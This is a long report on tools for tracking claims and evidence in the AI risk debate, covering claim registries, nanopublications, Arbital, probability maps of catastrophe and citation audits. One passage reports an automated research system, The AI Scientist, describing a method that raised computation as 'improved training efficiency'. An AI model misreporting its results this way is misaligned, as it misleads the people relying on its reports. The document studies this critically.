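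The entry has a review date because all ten pairs are models from 2025 or earlier. It could become misleading even if nobody finds a mistake in it, as may have happened with Hadshar's 2023 statement about the lack of examples of power-seeking.

For CR-1, Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. It also relayed public anecdotes, consistent with its own tests, about agents doing exceptionally well on problems where progress takes little effort to verify. CR-1 compares two kinds of task, but the finding compares agents with people and the anecdotes cover only one of the two kinds, so "partly supports" seems right here as well.

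### When a premise is withdrawn

If entries list the premises they depend on, software can trace the effects of a change. In a rough reconstruction of the argument for improving models' reasoning, CR-2 appears alongside CR-3, an unstated premise added because knowing the cause of a weakness doesn't by itself show that anyone needs to make a special effort to fix it.

- CR-4 (conclusion): Extra effort to improve models' reasoning about unverifiable questions would be particularly valuable.
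  - CR-3 (unstated): Ordinary progress in AI will not improve it soon enough.
    - CR-2: Models are worse at such questions because of how developers train them.
      - M-1: Thinking greatly improves the same models at maths and coding.
  - R-1: Reducing the risks of AI involves many tasks nobody can verify.

Suppose the evidence for M-1 turns out to be faulty and an editor changes its status to "withdrawn". The software follows the links upwards and marks CR-2, CR-3 and CR-4 "needs review", but does not mark R-1.

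A reviewer then starts with the lowest flagged claim. Without M-1, the ten comparisons might show only that thinking barely helps these models on any task, so they no longer support CR-2. If other evidence supports CR-2, the reviewer can restore it and clear the two flags above it. If not, the reviewer moves on to CR-3, which is open to doubt for a reason unrelated to M-1. Cooper and colleagues report that scores on their tests have risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of flattening, so ordinary progress might be enough.

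With CR-3 in doubt, the conclusion is open again. A defender could reply that timing matters most. Cooper and colleagues want models to become useful for reducing risk early relative to when they gain dangerous abilities, and extra effort could make that happen sooner even if the models are already improving. The conclusion may well survive on these grounds, but the reply replaces CR-3 with a weaker premise, which needs its own entry and evidence.

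If the software flags too many claims for review, people may start to ignore the flags. If every claim had three others depending on it, withdrawing one would flag 39 claims within three steps (3 + 9 + 27). Editors can reduce the number by recording which premises a claim requires and which only add support, much as an argument map does with shared and separate brackets. Missing flags are harder to notice. If nobody had recorded CR-3, the software would have had no path from M-1 to the conclusion and would not have warned anyone.

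Someone also has to enter the change into the software. KBase has a rule that claims should be revised when new projects shift the balance of evidence or add conflicting results, but this works only if somebody reads the new projects with the old claims in mind.

### The same links, filed by source

An evidence index contains the same links as a registry, but a reader looks up a study and finds the claims that cite it. Part of the index entry for the dataset paper might look like this:

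| Claim | Relation of the paper to the claim |
|---|---|
| Thinking does little to help models judge arguments | Supports |
| Models are worse at unverifiable tasks because of how developers train them (CR-2) | Partly supports |
| More capable models are better judges of arguments | Supports |
| Experts can agree about an argument's quality without knowing whether its conclusion is true | Partly supports |
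| A model's verdict on an argument can replace an expert's | Contradicts, for the models tested |

A registry would list these as five entries, each with a respectable source. The index shows that all five share one source, so a flaw in it would affect them all. The most likely flaw is its reliance on one rater. Emery Cooper scored 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater scored 211, and the ranking of models by error uses only Cooper's scores. If she has unusual standards for a good argument, all five claims could be inaccurate. The newer and larger dataset behind the August tests is somewhat reassuring. Four to six people independently scored about 50 of its arguments, and the experts generally agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them.

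An index that lists only documents can still miss a shared source. The research group Epoch AI publishes scores on its website for how well models judge arguments, but it takes them from the public leaderboard that Cooper's group runs. A writer who cited the August post, the leaderboard and Epoch AI's page would seem to have three sources, but all three use the same set of expert ratings. The index therefore needs an entry for the underlying data as well as for each document.

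### Nanopublications, Wikidata and LongtermWiki

For years, scientists have published individual claims in a format called the nanopublication. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes its three parts. The assertion contains the claim in a form computers can read. The provenance explains how the claim came about, for example by linking to the method behind a finding. The publication information records who created the nanopublication and when. In an example from *Nanopublications* (2018), the assertion is that two things interact, and the provenance traces it to a study in a 1985 paper. By 2018, there were more than 10 million nanopublications, mostly in the life sciences.

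Keeping the last two parts separate helps readers find where an error came from. The 1985 study might be sound, but the person who turned it into a nanopublication decades later might have misread it. Readers can see that the study and the nanopublication are the work of different people and check each separately.

Many nanopublications also have an address that contains a hash, a code computed from their content. If anyone alters the content, the code no longer matches. *Provenance-Centered Dataset of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2015) uses such addresses so that readers can verify that they have the original version of a claim about two drugs, though a matching code doesn't show that the claim is true. Anyone who wants to correct an entry has to publish a new one, and people who cited the old one need some way to find out about it. In the system described in *A Unified Nanopublication Model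 for Effective and User-Friendly Access to the Elements* (2020), a reviewer's comment is also a nanopublication, with its own author and date and a link to the exact paragraph it is about.

Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, aims to record what particular sources say, whether or not scientists still agree with them. In its terminology, a claim pairs a property of something with a value, such as "location" with "Germany", and sometimes includes a qualifier that limits it to a certain period. A claim with references and a rank is called a statement. Editors can rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. For example, they can keep the statement that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos, with its references, and mark it deprecated so that ordinary searches of the database leave it out.

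An editor could give the story of the drone that "killed" its operator a deprecated rank, with a reference to Hamilton's correction. Carlsmith's 5% estimate was a correct record of his view in 2021, so it should keep a normal rank, and his later estimate should get the preferred rank. Once a preferred statement exists, searches and Wikipedia's fact boxes use it by default and drop the normal ones, according to a participant in a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the software's developers track their work. The participant adds that few people know this rule explicitly, though few seem to object to the results. Readers would therefore see only Carlsmith's later figure unless they looked for the earlier one.

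Neither format records reasoning very well. Wikidata's statements have no field for the steps between a reference and a claim. Nanopublications can link to a method, but none of their three parts has to list premises or alternatives. That is probably fine for a claim that two drugs interact, but less so for a claim such as CR-2, where most of the doubt is about the inference.

LongtermWiki, an experimental AI-focused wiki written by language models, tried to go further. Its 2026 design included "reasoning traces", meant to set out the reasoning behind a claim alongside its citations. The wiki needs them because Anthropic's model Claude estimates many of the percentages on its pages, and a figure without a citation may be only the model's guess. According to the project, it archived its database of statements in March 2026. One small experiment can't show that the idea is unworkable, but a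 basic page cost only about $3 to $6 to write, an advantage over Arbital, which had given individual claims their own pages years earlier but had to rely on people to write them.

### Handing the work to language models

Writing the entry for CR-2 required two documents, a count of ten comparisons and several decisions about wording. A long report on AI risk might contain hundreds of claims, and someone would have to keep their entries current. Two recent proposals would have language models do most of this work.

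Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a system called provenance tracing. A reader who clicked on a claim would see the chain of citations behind it, the original data and a reliability score for each link. Models would first split documents into single claims and tag each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. They would then build a tree by following the citations, and the citations in those sources, and would estimate the likely connections where an author left them implicit. Another program would score the sources and look for groups that only cite each other. Public databases would store the results, and people could endorse or dispute individual links.

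The system would suit cases like the tank story. Forethought, a research organisation, sees no obvious technical obstacle to building it, but warns that errors could accumulate as models work from the output of earlier steps. Suppose a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would then judge every link correctly in about 77% of five-link chains and 60% of ten-link chains.

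Cost is a smaller problem when readers share the results. Forethought estimates the cost of a related tool that would check every sentence for misleading rhetoric and misused citations. It assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, that each page has 20 sentences, and that the tool calls a model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens each time (a token is a fragment of a word). That comes to three million tokens per hour of reading, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that for everything they read, but one person could pay once to check a report and share the results with thousands of other readers.

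Sourbut and Goldhaber, of the Future of Life Foundation, call their version a "full epistemic stack". The bottom layer records observations and who made them. The middle layer records how people derived claims from evidence and, separately, how others have answered those claims. At the top layer, readers decide what to believe. Sourbut and Goldhaber think some earlier tools failed to spread because the tools required everyone to use explicit probabilities or fixed rules. They would therefore keep judgments of trust out of the shared record and let each reader or application add its own. Forethought's design, by contrast, puts a reliability score on every link.

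People disagree about how much a purely conceptual argument about AI risk is worth. Under Sourbut and Goldhaber's design, a sceptic and a believer could use the same entries and weigh them differently. They would at least know that they disagreed about the weights and not about what Hadshar or Carlsmith wrote. Sourbut and Goldhaber expect that getting anyone to use the system will be the hardest part, and they admit that many ambitious projects of this kind have achieved very little.

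Checking reports written by AI agents is a related problem. These agents usually log their searches and the code they run, but Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that even a complete log doesn't show which passage supports which sentence. They propose four measures: how many claims have a link to evidence, whether the links are sound, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. *LEDGER* (2026) presents a system that organizes the log's records around the agent's claims after the agent has finished, so that a human reviewer can trace a reported result to the actions and checks behind it.

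### Finding a passage and judging an inference

Checking that a source contains a statement is mainly a matter of searching, but searching can be difficult. Search tools often look for passages that resemble the claim. In an example from Rasheed and colleagues, a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return papers that mention both the treatment and the symptom, including papers that found no benefit. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026), a study of how well sources support Wikipedia's biographies, found that even recent models designed to sort search results by relevance still had difficulty retrieving complex evidence.

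An inference can fail even when every quotation is accurate. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, had to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The method it tried raised accuracy but also required more computation, and the system reported this as "improved training efficiency". A tool that compared the accuracy figures in the paper with those in the log would have found nothing wrong.

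One text in the dataset of critiques is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Premise 1 is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Premise 2 is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in premise 2, because calling all her beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that one between 0.95 and 1. Cooper and colleagues describe the model's score for the first critique as one of its largest mistakes, but of a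 fairly typical kind, in which it reached the wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

Newer models do better. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests, and the main one, weighted 60%, is apparently an enlarged version of this dataset. It has 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. A model scores each argument, and its result, according to Epoch AI, is the correlation between its scores and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree, even an ideal judge would get only about 85. The second test, weighted 20%, checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, a mistake that would also invalidate a probability tree. The third, also weighted 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly about agents who face accurate predictions of their own behaviour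 or deal with near copies of themselves.

A perfect model would therefore score about 91 on the index (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, 73.6 ± 2.1. Little of the shortfall comes from decision theory, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. On the other two tests, even the best models scored well below the achievable maximum.

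These scores are the closest available measure of whether a model could fill in a registry's inference field, but the arguments in the test are objections to short texts, and few of them involve a step from an experimental result to a general claim. A correlation also doesn't reflect consistent leniency. A model that scored every argument 0.2 too high would have the same correlation as one that matched the experts exactly, but it would approve many more bad inferences if the registry accepted everything above 0.5. Someone could correct for this by first comparing the model's scores with experts' scores on a sample of entries.

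Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on judging arguments around August 2027, meaning that a model would agree with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. Emery Cooper is one of those experts for nearly all of the arguments, and the only one for many.

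## Attempts to map and catalogue the AI risk debate

Before language models could do some of the work, anyone who wanted a map of the AI risk debate had to write it or find volunteers who would. The most ambitious attempt, Arbital, ran from 2015 to 2017 with full-time programmers, outside investors and one very prolific writer. Smaller projects have followed, and their makers usually describe the design in detail but say much less about the users.

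### Arbital's claim pages

In 2014 Yudkowsky pitched the idea to Alexei Andreev, a programmer. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) recalls that he looked into similar earlier projects, found "a huge graveyard", and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, reasoning that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. By that summer they planned to explain concepts better than Wikipedia, host debates, notify users of anything relevant to them, and rate both the content and its writers. Yudkowsky's description of the design was 55 pages long.

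The team started with explanations. They cared most about AI safety, but they doubted that a site devoted to it and written mostly by Yudkowsky would be widely accepted, so in 2016 they turned to mathematics. At the peak of this phase, about a dozen regular contributors wrote a few pages a week. Between 50 and 200 people read the site each day, most of them redirected from an older guide by Yudkowsky. Many people told the team they wanted intuitive explanations of maths, but hardly anyone would write them.

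The team then moved on to debate and built the site around claims. Each claim was a page with a single proposition, and readers voted by giving a probability or marking how far they agreed. Bloggers could reuse a claim page in their posts, so that everyone could see where people agreed and disagreed. The site resembled a claim registry, but it recorded readers' opinions instead of each claim's status. The team had ruled out argument trees, in which objections branch into rebuttals and then counter-rebuttals. Andreev thought them hard to read and laborious to create and maintain.

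At the start of 2017 Andreev burned out, took a month off, and came back convinced that debate would fail for the same reason as maths. In *What's up with Arbital?*, a discussion from that year, he wrote that people loved the idea of a debate platform because they imagined somebody else writing everything, while they would read some of it later and maybe leave a comment. He admitted that he was no more willing to write than they were. His two colleagues wanted to continue with debate and left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging platform, burned out again, and began shutting down the company.

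In the same discussion he called the claims feature "moderately successful". He gave no figures, and the dozen regular writers belong to the maths phase, so it is unclear what he was counting. The remark doesn't conflict with his gloomier conclusion, because a feature can work well for the few people who use it.

Andreev's explanation is not the only possible one, because Arbital was also hard to join. *Arbital as single conversational locus*, which announced the debate phase, promised a closed beta that would accept people a few at a time, and Arbital told prospective users that it would grow slowly by invitation to protect quality. By default, newcomers could only propose comments, which a page's owner then had to approve. Several people in the 2017 discussion said they had never realised that Arbital wanted them. Andreev replied that the team had approached people who already blogged a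 lot and liked the idea, and that less keen people would presumably have done even less. That may be right, but the team never tested it by opening Arbital to everyone.

Commenters on Andreev's postmortem gave further explanations. Yudkowsky wrote that his design included incentives for writers, but the team ran out of time to build them. An early organiser of the Czech Wikipedia said that Wikipedia depends on a dedicated community with its own hierarchy and rewards, and saw little sign that Arbital had planned for one. Another commenter, whom the team had asked for maths pages, wrote almost nothing and preferred answering questions on a maths forum, where each answer helped a particular person with a specific confusion and that person said thank you.

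Together, these accounts are decent evidence that few people will write modular explanations or claims without pay for a new site with a small audience. They don't rule out that people would do it under better conditions, as volunteers do for Wikipedia.

Arbital's pages outlasted the company. By February 2025 the old site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the team behind LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI risk debate takes place, moved the public pages there with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words. The team also revived the claims feature, because LessWrong had once had a nearly identical one. In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, the team wrote that most of the articles had found fewer readers than they deserved, perhaps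 because the platform never took off.

### Maps drawn by small teams

A small team can avoid Arbital's problem by doing all the writing itself. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) did this in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which presents a diagram of disputed hypotheses. Their notes cover 15 hypotheses, each worded as a question. One is whether AI abilities will jump suddenly to human level, which would leave less time to correct mistakes. Another is whether small problems could build up to a catastrophe as people come to rely on AI. Arrows in the diagram show which other hypotheses, research approaches or disaster scenarios each answer favours. Cottier and Shah warn that an arrow stands for evidence or a loose relation, not logical implication.

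The diagram leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. This keeps it readable but limits it to disagreements among people who mostly accept that there is a problem. A sceptic who rejects one of the omitted premises won't find that disagreement in the diagram.

A commenter asked why the map had an arrow from AI that acts like a goal-directed agent to humans being "economically outcompeted". The person who replied, some months after the map appeared, could not "be certain of the original reason", having never written it down in detail, and so reconstructed a plausible one. An inference field in a claim registry should prevent this kind of loss, which here happened within months, while the map's makers were still available to ask. The same person also rejected another possible arrow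 as too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget", so a missing arrow might mean that two ideas are unrelated, or only that the diagram had no room for the link.

About 30 later posts and comments, including literature reviews and other attempts to map the field, link to the map. The last link dates from December 2022. Cottier and Shah hoped researchers would use the map to find where they disagreed with each other, but it is unknown whether any did.

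The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, set out to turn their diagram into a working model. The team consisted of outside volunteers and staff at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which paid for one year. They reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and built a map in modules, on topics such as hardware progress, the speed of AI development and the difficulty of alignment. The modules fed into estimates of two kinds of catastrophe, one in which an AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and one in which people gradually lose control.

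The second stage was to collect probabilities from experts and use them to run the model as a calculation. This went more slowly. Englander, one of the project's leaders, reported at one point that the team had not got to much of the quantitative work or to formally eliciting estimates from experts. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial version of the software that could take in probability estimates. Editing the full model required a paid licence for the commercial program it ran on, which probably limited its spread.

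*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, later produced as part of MTAIR, presents a quantitative model with one layer for uncertainty about what will happen and a second for the spread of expert opinion. Two meteorologists seldom give a 15% and an 80% chance of rain for the same day, but experts on AI risk differ by at least that much. Averaging their estimates would hide this disagreement. If half the experts say 1% and the other half say 99%, the average is 50%, the same as if every expert had said 50%. The two situations call for quite different research, because in the first some experts are badly wrong and it would be worth finding out which.

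AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, catalogued the arguments in a wiki rather than a diagram. *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* groups them by the scenario they point to and gives several an "apparent status". One argument is that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent "species" of AI would take control from humans. AI Impacts rates this "somewhat suggestive", but objects that intelligence in animals does not generally go with dominance. Another argument is that people will lose control to AI because it will be much faster and more competent. AI Impacts calls this suggestive but invalid as stated, because people already own software that far outperforms them and have not lost power to it.

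Short verdicts with reasons are useful and take far less work to write than full registry entries. However, the page has no rule for combining them into its overall judgment that the evidence "appears to suggest" a substantial risk. AI Impacts warns that the arguments may be different ways of thinking about the same situation rather than independent evidence, so a reader can't simply count them. According to the page, the likelihood of the main scenario depends strongly on the reader's prior probability that an arbitrary risk could destroy the world. A reader who starts with a very low prior can accept every verdict on the page and still not be worried.

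Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the last edit to the page in July 2024. A notice at the top still says that the page is being actively worked on and may be incoherent or inaccurate.

### Language models as map-makers

The makers of these maps read the texts themselves, but *AMTAIR*, a thesis project, uses language models. The system turns a written argument into a Bayesian network in two stages. First, a model extracts the main variables from the text and identifies which influence which. For example, it might turn a short passage about AI into a chain running from the development of human-level AI to an "intelligence explosion", then to power-seeking, then to existential risk. A person can check this structure before the second stage, in which the system generates a question for every probability the network requires and searches the text for answers.

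Most texts don't give numerical probabilities. A writer calls something "likely", or doesn't say how likely it is. In the thesis's demonstration, the text says that when it rains "we usually don't run the sprinkler", and the system assigns about a 1% chance to the sprinkler running in the rain. Many people would take "usually don't" to allow 10% or 20%.

When the text gives no hint at all, the system assumes as little as it can, which for a yes-or-no question means 50%. The thesis calls such estimates conservative, but they can be alarming. One of its examples puts existential risk at 65% if AI systems seek power and 0.1% if they don't, with an overall figure of 10%. Those numbers imply about a 15% chance of power-seeking. If the writer had omitted the overall figure and said nothing about how likely power-seeking is, the system would fill in 50%, and the risk would come to 33%:

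0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 33%

A reader who saw only the finished network might think the writer believed that.

The chapter on the system's design does not report how often the system gets the structure and the numbers right, and says that comprehensive validation "remains future work". It also notes that separate runs on the same text may produce slightly different networks. Some researchers apparently began using only the first-stage outlines, which, unlike the probabilities, a person can check by rereading the text.

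*Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and substantially revised by September 2026, has more extensive checks. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects between April 2018 and March 2026. At each step, two language models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest had said about AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to infer.

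The models labelled each premise as one of five kinds: a fact about the past or present, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, except pairs from the same person. For each pair, they checked whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counts as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other disagreements.

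Comparing Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, revealed seven disagreements and three roots. The first root is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the other disagreements depend on it, including one over whether turbojets or perpetual motion machines are the better analogy for AI safety. The second root is whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones. The third is whether countermeasures will emerge as they have for past technologies, given that an existential disaster would allow no second try. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

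Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 7,477 pairs on existential risk in which the models located a clash.

| Kind of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact about past or present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Facts are the most common kind of premise, but causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots. In the debate over jobs, forecasts alone account for nearly half. The debate over AI companions seemed to depend more on values and definitions, but with only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to compare, those differences were not statistically significant.

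If this is right, an evidence index would settle only a minority of disagreements about existential risk. It can show whether a source supports a factual premise, but people mostly disagree about what will happen and why.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction on 30 of the summaries. In the November 2025 output, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and they reported that the models had missed arguments. In the June 2026 output, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing made up. This large improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the students used the same 30 summaries both times. They also compared the chains with model-written summaries, so the check could not catch anything the summaries had left out or distorted.

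The table also depends on later steps that the students did not check, in which models find the clashes and label them. Some labels are debatable. For example, the models classed the third root in the LeCun comparison as factual because LeCun's premise is about history. But no one can look up whether a historical pattern will hold for an unprecedented danger, so "forecast" or "causal" would be at least as good a label.

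Value judgments are harder to identify because speakers often leave them unstated. The models inferred 42.5% of the value judgments in the data. If they tended to miss values that speakers took for granted, they would undercount disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the method recovers many unstated values, and that another project, in which opposing experts talked directly for months, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. That agreement is fairly reassuring, but podcast guests are a particular group, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views.

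### The 2026 map of the doom debate

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on research projects, built a map in 2026 that leaves the probabilities to its users. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a website where people enter their own numbers into a shared tree. They first choose a danger, such as human extinction or the release of a bioweapon, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree then splits possible futures at four points:

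1. Does AI make the danger worse, or not?
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from one AI system or from several?
3. If it comes from one, does that system have an internal model of the danger it is causing? (An automatic missile detector that triggers a nuclear strike might not.)
4. If it has such a model, does it expect the danger to happen, or is it making a mistake?

At each split the site combines the branches in the same way. If E is the danger and A is the set of futures in which AI makes it worse, then

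P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

Suppose a user gives A an 80% chance of being true, and puts the danger at 20% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The total danger is (80% × 20%) + (20% × 5%) = 17%. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the tree covers every future, so the user doesn't have to add a few percentage points at the end for missed routes.

The site's sensitivity analysis shows how much the total changes when each number changes. In this example, raising the 20% by five points adds four points to the total, because that figure applies in 80% of futures. Raising the 80% by five points adds only 0.75, because the danger is just 15 points higher on one side of the split than on the other. Users can also enter a range for each number and see how much the range of the total would narrow if they became more certain about one number.

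The crux analysis compares two people by showing, for each number, how far one person's total would move if they adopted the other's value and kept everything else the same. In Herrington's example, person A thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance if several AI systems pose the danger, and B says 15%. Accepting B's figure would move A's total by 2.2 points, so A must give that kind of future about a 44% chance (44% of five points is 2.2). Sometimes adopting the other person's number widens the gap, which happens when A is more pessimistic than B about everything except that one question.

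Changing one number at a time can make a disagreement look smaller than it is. For example, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5.1% to 11.6% if he adopted only Soares's figure for alignment, and to 12.2% if he adopted only Soares's figure for disempowerment. These are gains of about 6 and 7 points, but adopting both figures would raise his total by 22 points, to 27%. The doom map also multiplies numbers along each branch, so the bars in its crux analysis generally won't add up to the gap between two people's estimates.

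The site includes preset worldviews for prominent figures, which a language model estimated from their public statements. Herrington notes that these people have not endorsed them. Few people have ever stated a probability that the single most dangerous AI will expect the harm it causes, so the model must have invented some of the numbers. A crux that the site finds between two of these worldviews is therefore weak evidence of where the two people disagree.

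Commenters liked the site but questioned the tree. One found it odd that the map includes a question about whether an AI has a model of the danger but none about whether AI progress will be fast or slow, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, or whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another thought the tree's last two splits were irrelevant to forecasting and cared most about the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous AI.

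The team replied that they made the third split because they realised that "AI" includes old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The dangers from a system that has some idea what it is doing seemed to them different in kind from those of a missile detector. They pointed out that users can change the period used for timelines. They conceded that any structure meant for everybody will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

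This answers the objection to the third split, but it doesn't deal with takeoff speed or alignment. The period sets a deadline for the catastrophe, and two people can agree on 30 years while one expects steady progress and the other a sudden leap in the last month. A user can allow for the difficulty of alignment only by adjusting the danger at several endpoints of the tree. Two users who disagree only about that difficulty would then see several small cruxes, none of them labelled as alignment. Koçak and colleagues found that a single question about the pace of progress lay behind most clashes between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The tree has no place for that question, probably because its team wanted splits that anyone could accept whatever their view of AI. Even so, they admit they find the first split hard to define precisely and have argued about it among themselves.

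### Readers nobody compared

Arbital is the only one of these projects with a published figure for daily readers, and that figure is from memory. Andreev remembers that many people read and loved Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule, which adapted itself to what each reader already knew. But he could not tell whether the format had helped or whether Yudkowsky had just written a good guide. To find out, the team would have had to give some readers the same text on an ordinary page and test both groups. Years later, LessWrong paid some test readers for their opinions on which Arbital articles to feature and in what order, which is useful for an editor but doesn't measure understanding.

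Arbital closed for lack of writers, and LongtermWiki archived its database of statements even though language models did the writing. Neither outcome shows whether people who read a claim page understood the argument any better, and a popular site could also have taught its readers nothing. Reader polls attached to a list of ten arguments for AI risk come closer to testing this, since they asked people what they thought.

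The best evidence that the tree changed anyone's mind comes from the team that built it. Herrington's team had given little thought to powerful, well-intentioned AI systems causing a catastrophe by mistake until they worked out the tree's fourth split, and they now consider it significantly more likely. They may well have corrected an oversight. But Tversky and Koehler's work suggests that people tend to raise their estimate of almost any possibility once it is spelled out, so the team could have raised theirs even if the scenario were far-fetched. The team also spent much longer on the tree than a visitor will, so visitors may not be affected in the same way.

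The doom map could easily collect better evidence if visitors gave their overall probability of catastrophe before seeing the tree. The map could then compare that answer with the total from the numbers they enter. If the two differed as widely as the superforecasters' figures for Carlsmith's argument did, visitors could choose which one to keep.

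## Audits of whether cited evidence supports the claims

An argument map or a claim registry is only useful if its links between claims and evidence are right. Researchers in several fields have audited such links by examining the support authors gave for a set of claims. Some of them looked at whether an outsider could check the claims at all, and others at whether the cited sources supported them.

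### What AI developers publish about their models

Companies that release AI models usually publish documents describing the tests they ran. Two papers at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, examined whether outsiders could verify the claims in these documents. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone else could reproduce 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

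Suppose a developer writes that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. To check this, an outsider would need to know which requests the testers used, what they counted as a refusal, and how many attempts they made. The developer may have a good reason to keep the requests secret, since publishing them could help people misuse the model. But if they stay secret, the claim would fail this kind of audit even if the 98% figure were correct.

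In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards (short documents describing a model) on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% were in between. Support was weaker for claims about safety, of which 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

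Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, which accounts for sampling error but not for a grader who is too strict or too lenient. Chaudhury's sample is much smaller, at 61 claims, so even if they were selected at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The two papers' rubrics also differ, so the gap between 21% and 38% doesn't show which documents are better.

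The weakness on safety also appears elsewhere. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 of 100 model cards on Hugging Face described the model's design and how its makers measured performance. Many also mentioned safety tests, but few described them in any depth. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so these figures may not apply to the biggest companies.

Publishing more would help, but only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that some safety details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret them, and recommends giving outside auditors deep, secure access to the companies.

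### LongtermWiki's citations

LongtermWiki, the wiki written by language models, also used a language model to check whether its citations supported the text. These are the results as exported in June 2026:

| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% |
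| Total | 3,490 | |

The wiki's headline figure is 83% accurate, which counts the citations with minor issues as accurate. Without them it is 57%.

The checker makes mistakes too, and they can change the result a lot. Leaving out the 64 citations it couldn't verify, the model rejected 518 of 3,426, or 15%. Suppose it catches 80% of bad citations but also rejects 10% of good ones. If x is the true share of bad citations, then

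0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.15

and x is only about 7%. If instead it never rejects a good citation but misses half of the bad ones, the true share is 30%. People could find out which is closer by rechecking a few hundred citations by hand, including some that the model had passed. It would also be worth using a different model as the checker, because a model that misread a source while writing a page may well misread it the same way when checking.

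### Wrong citations in medicine

The best figures on human authors come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any claim that an author attributes to a source. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% of all quotations that were major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all. For example, one author cited sources for the state of short-term memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the sources never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the original described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

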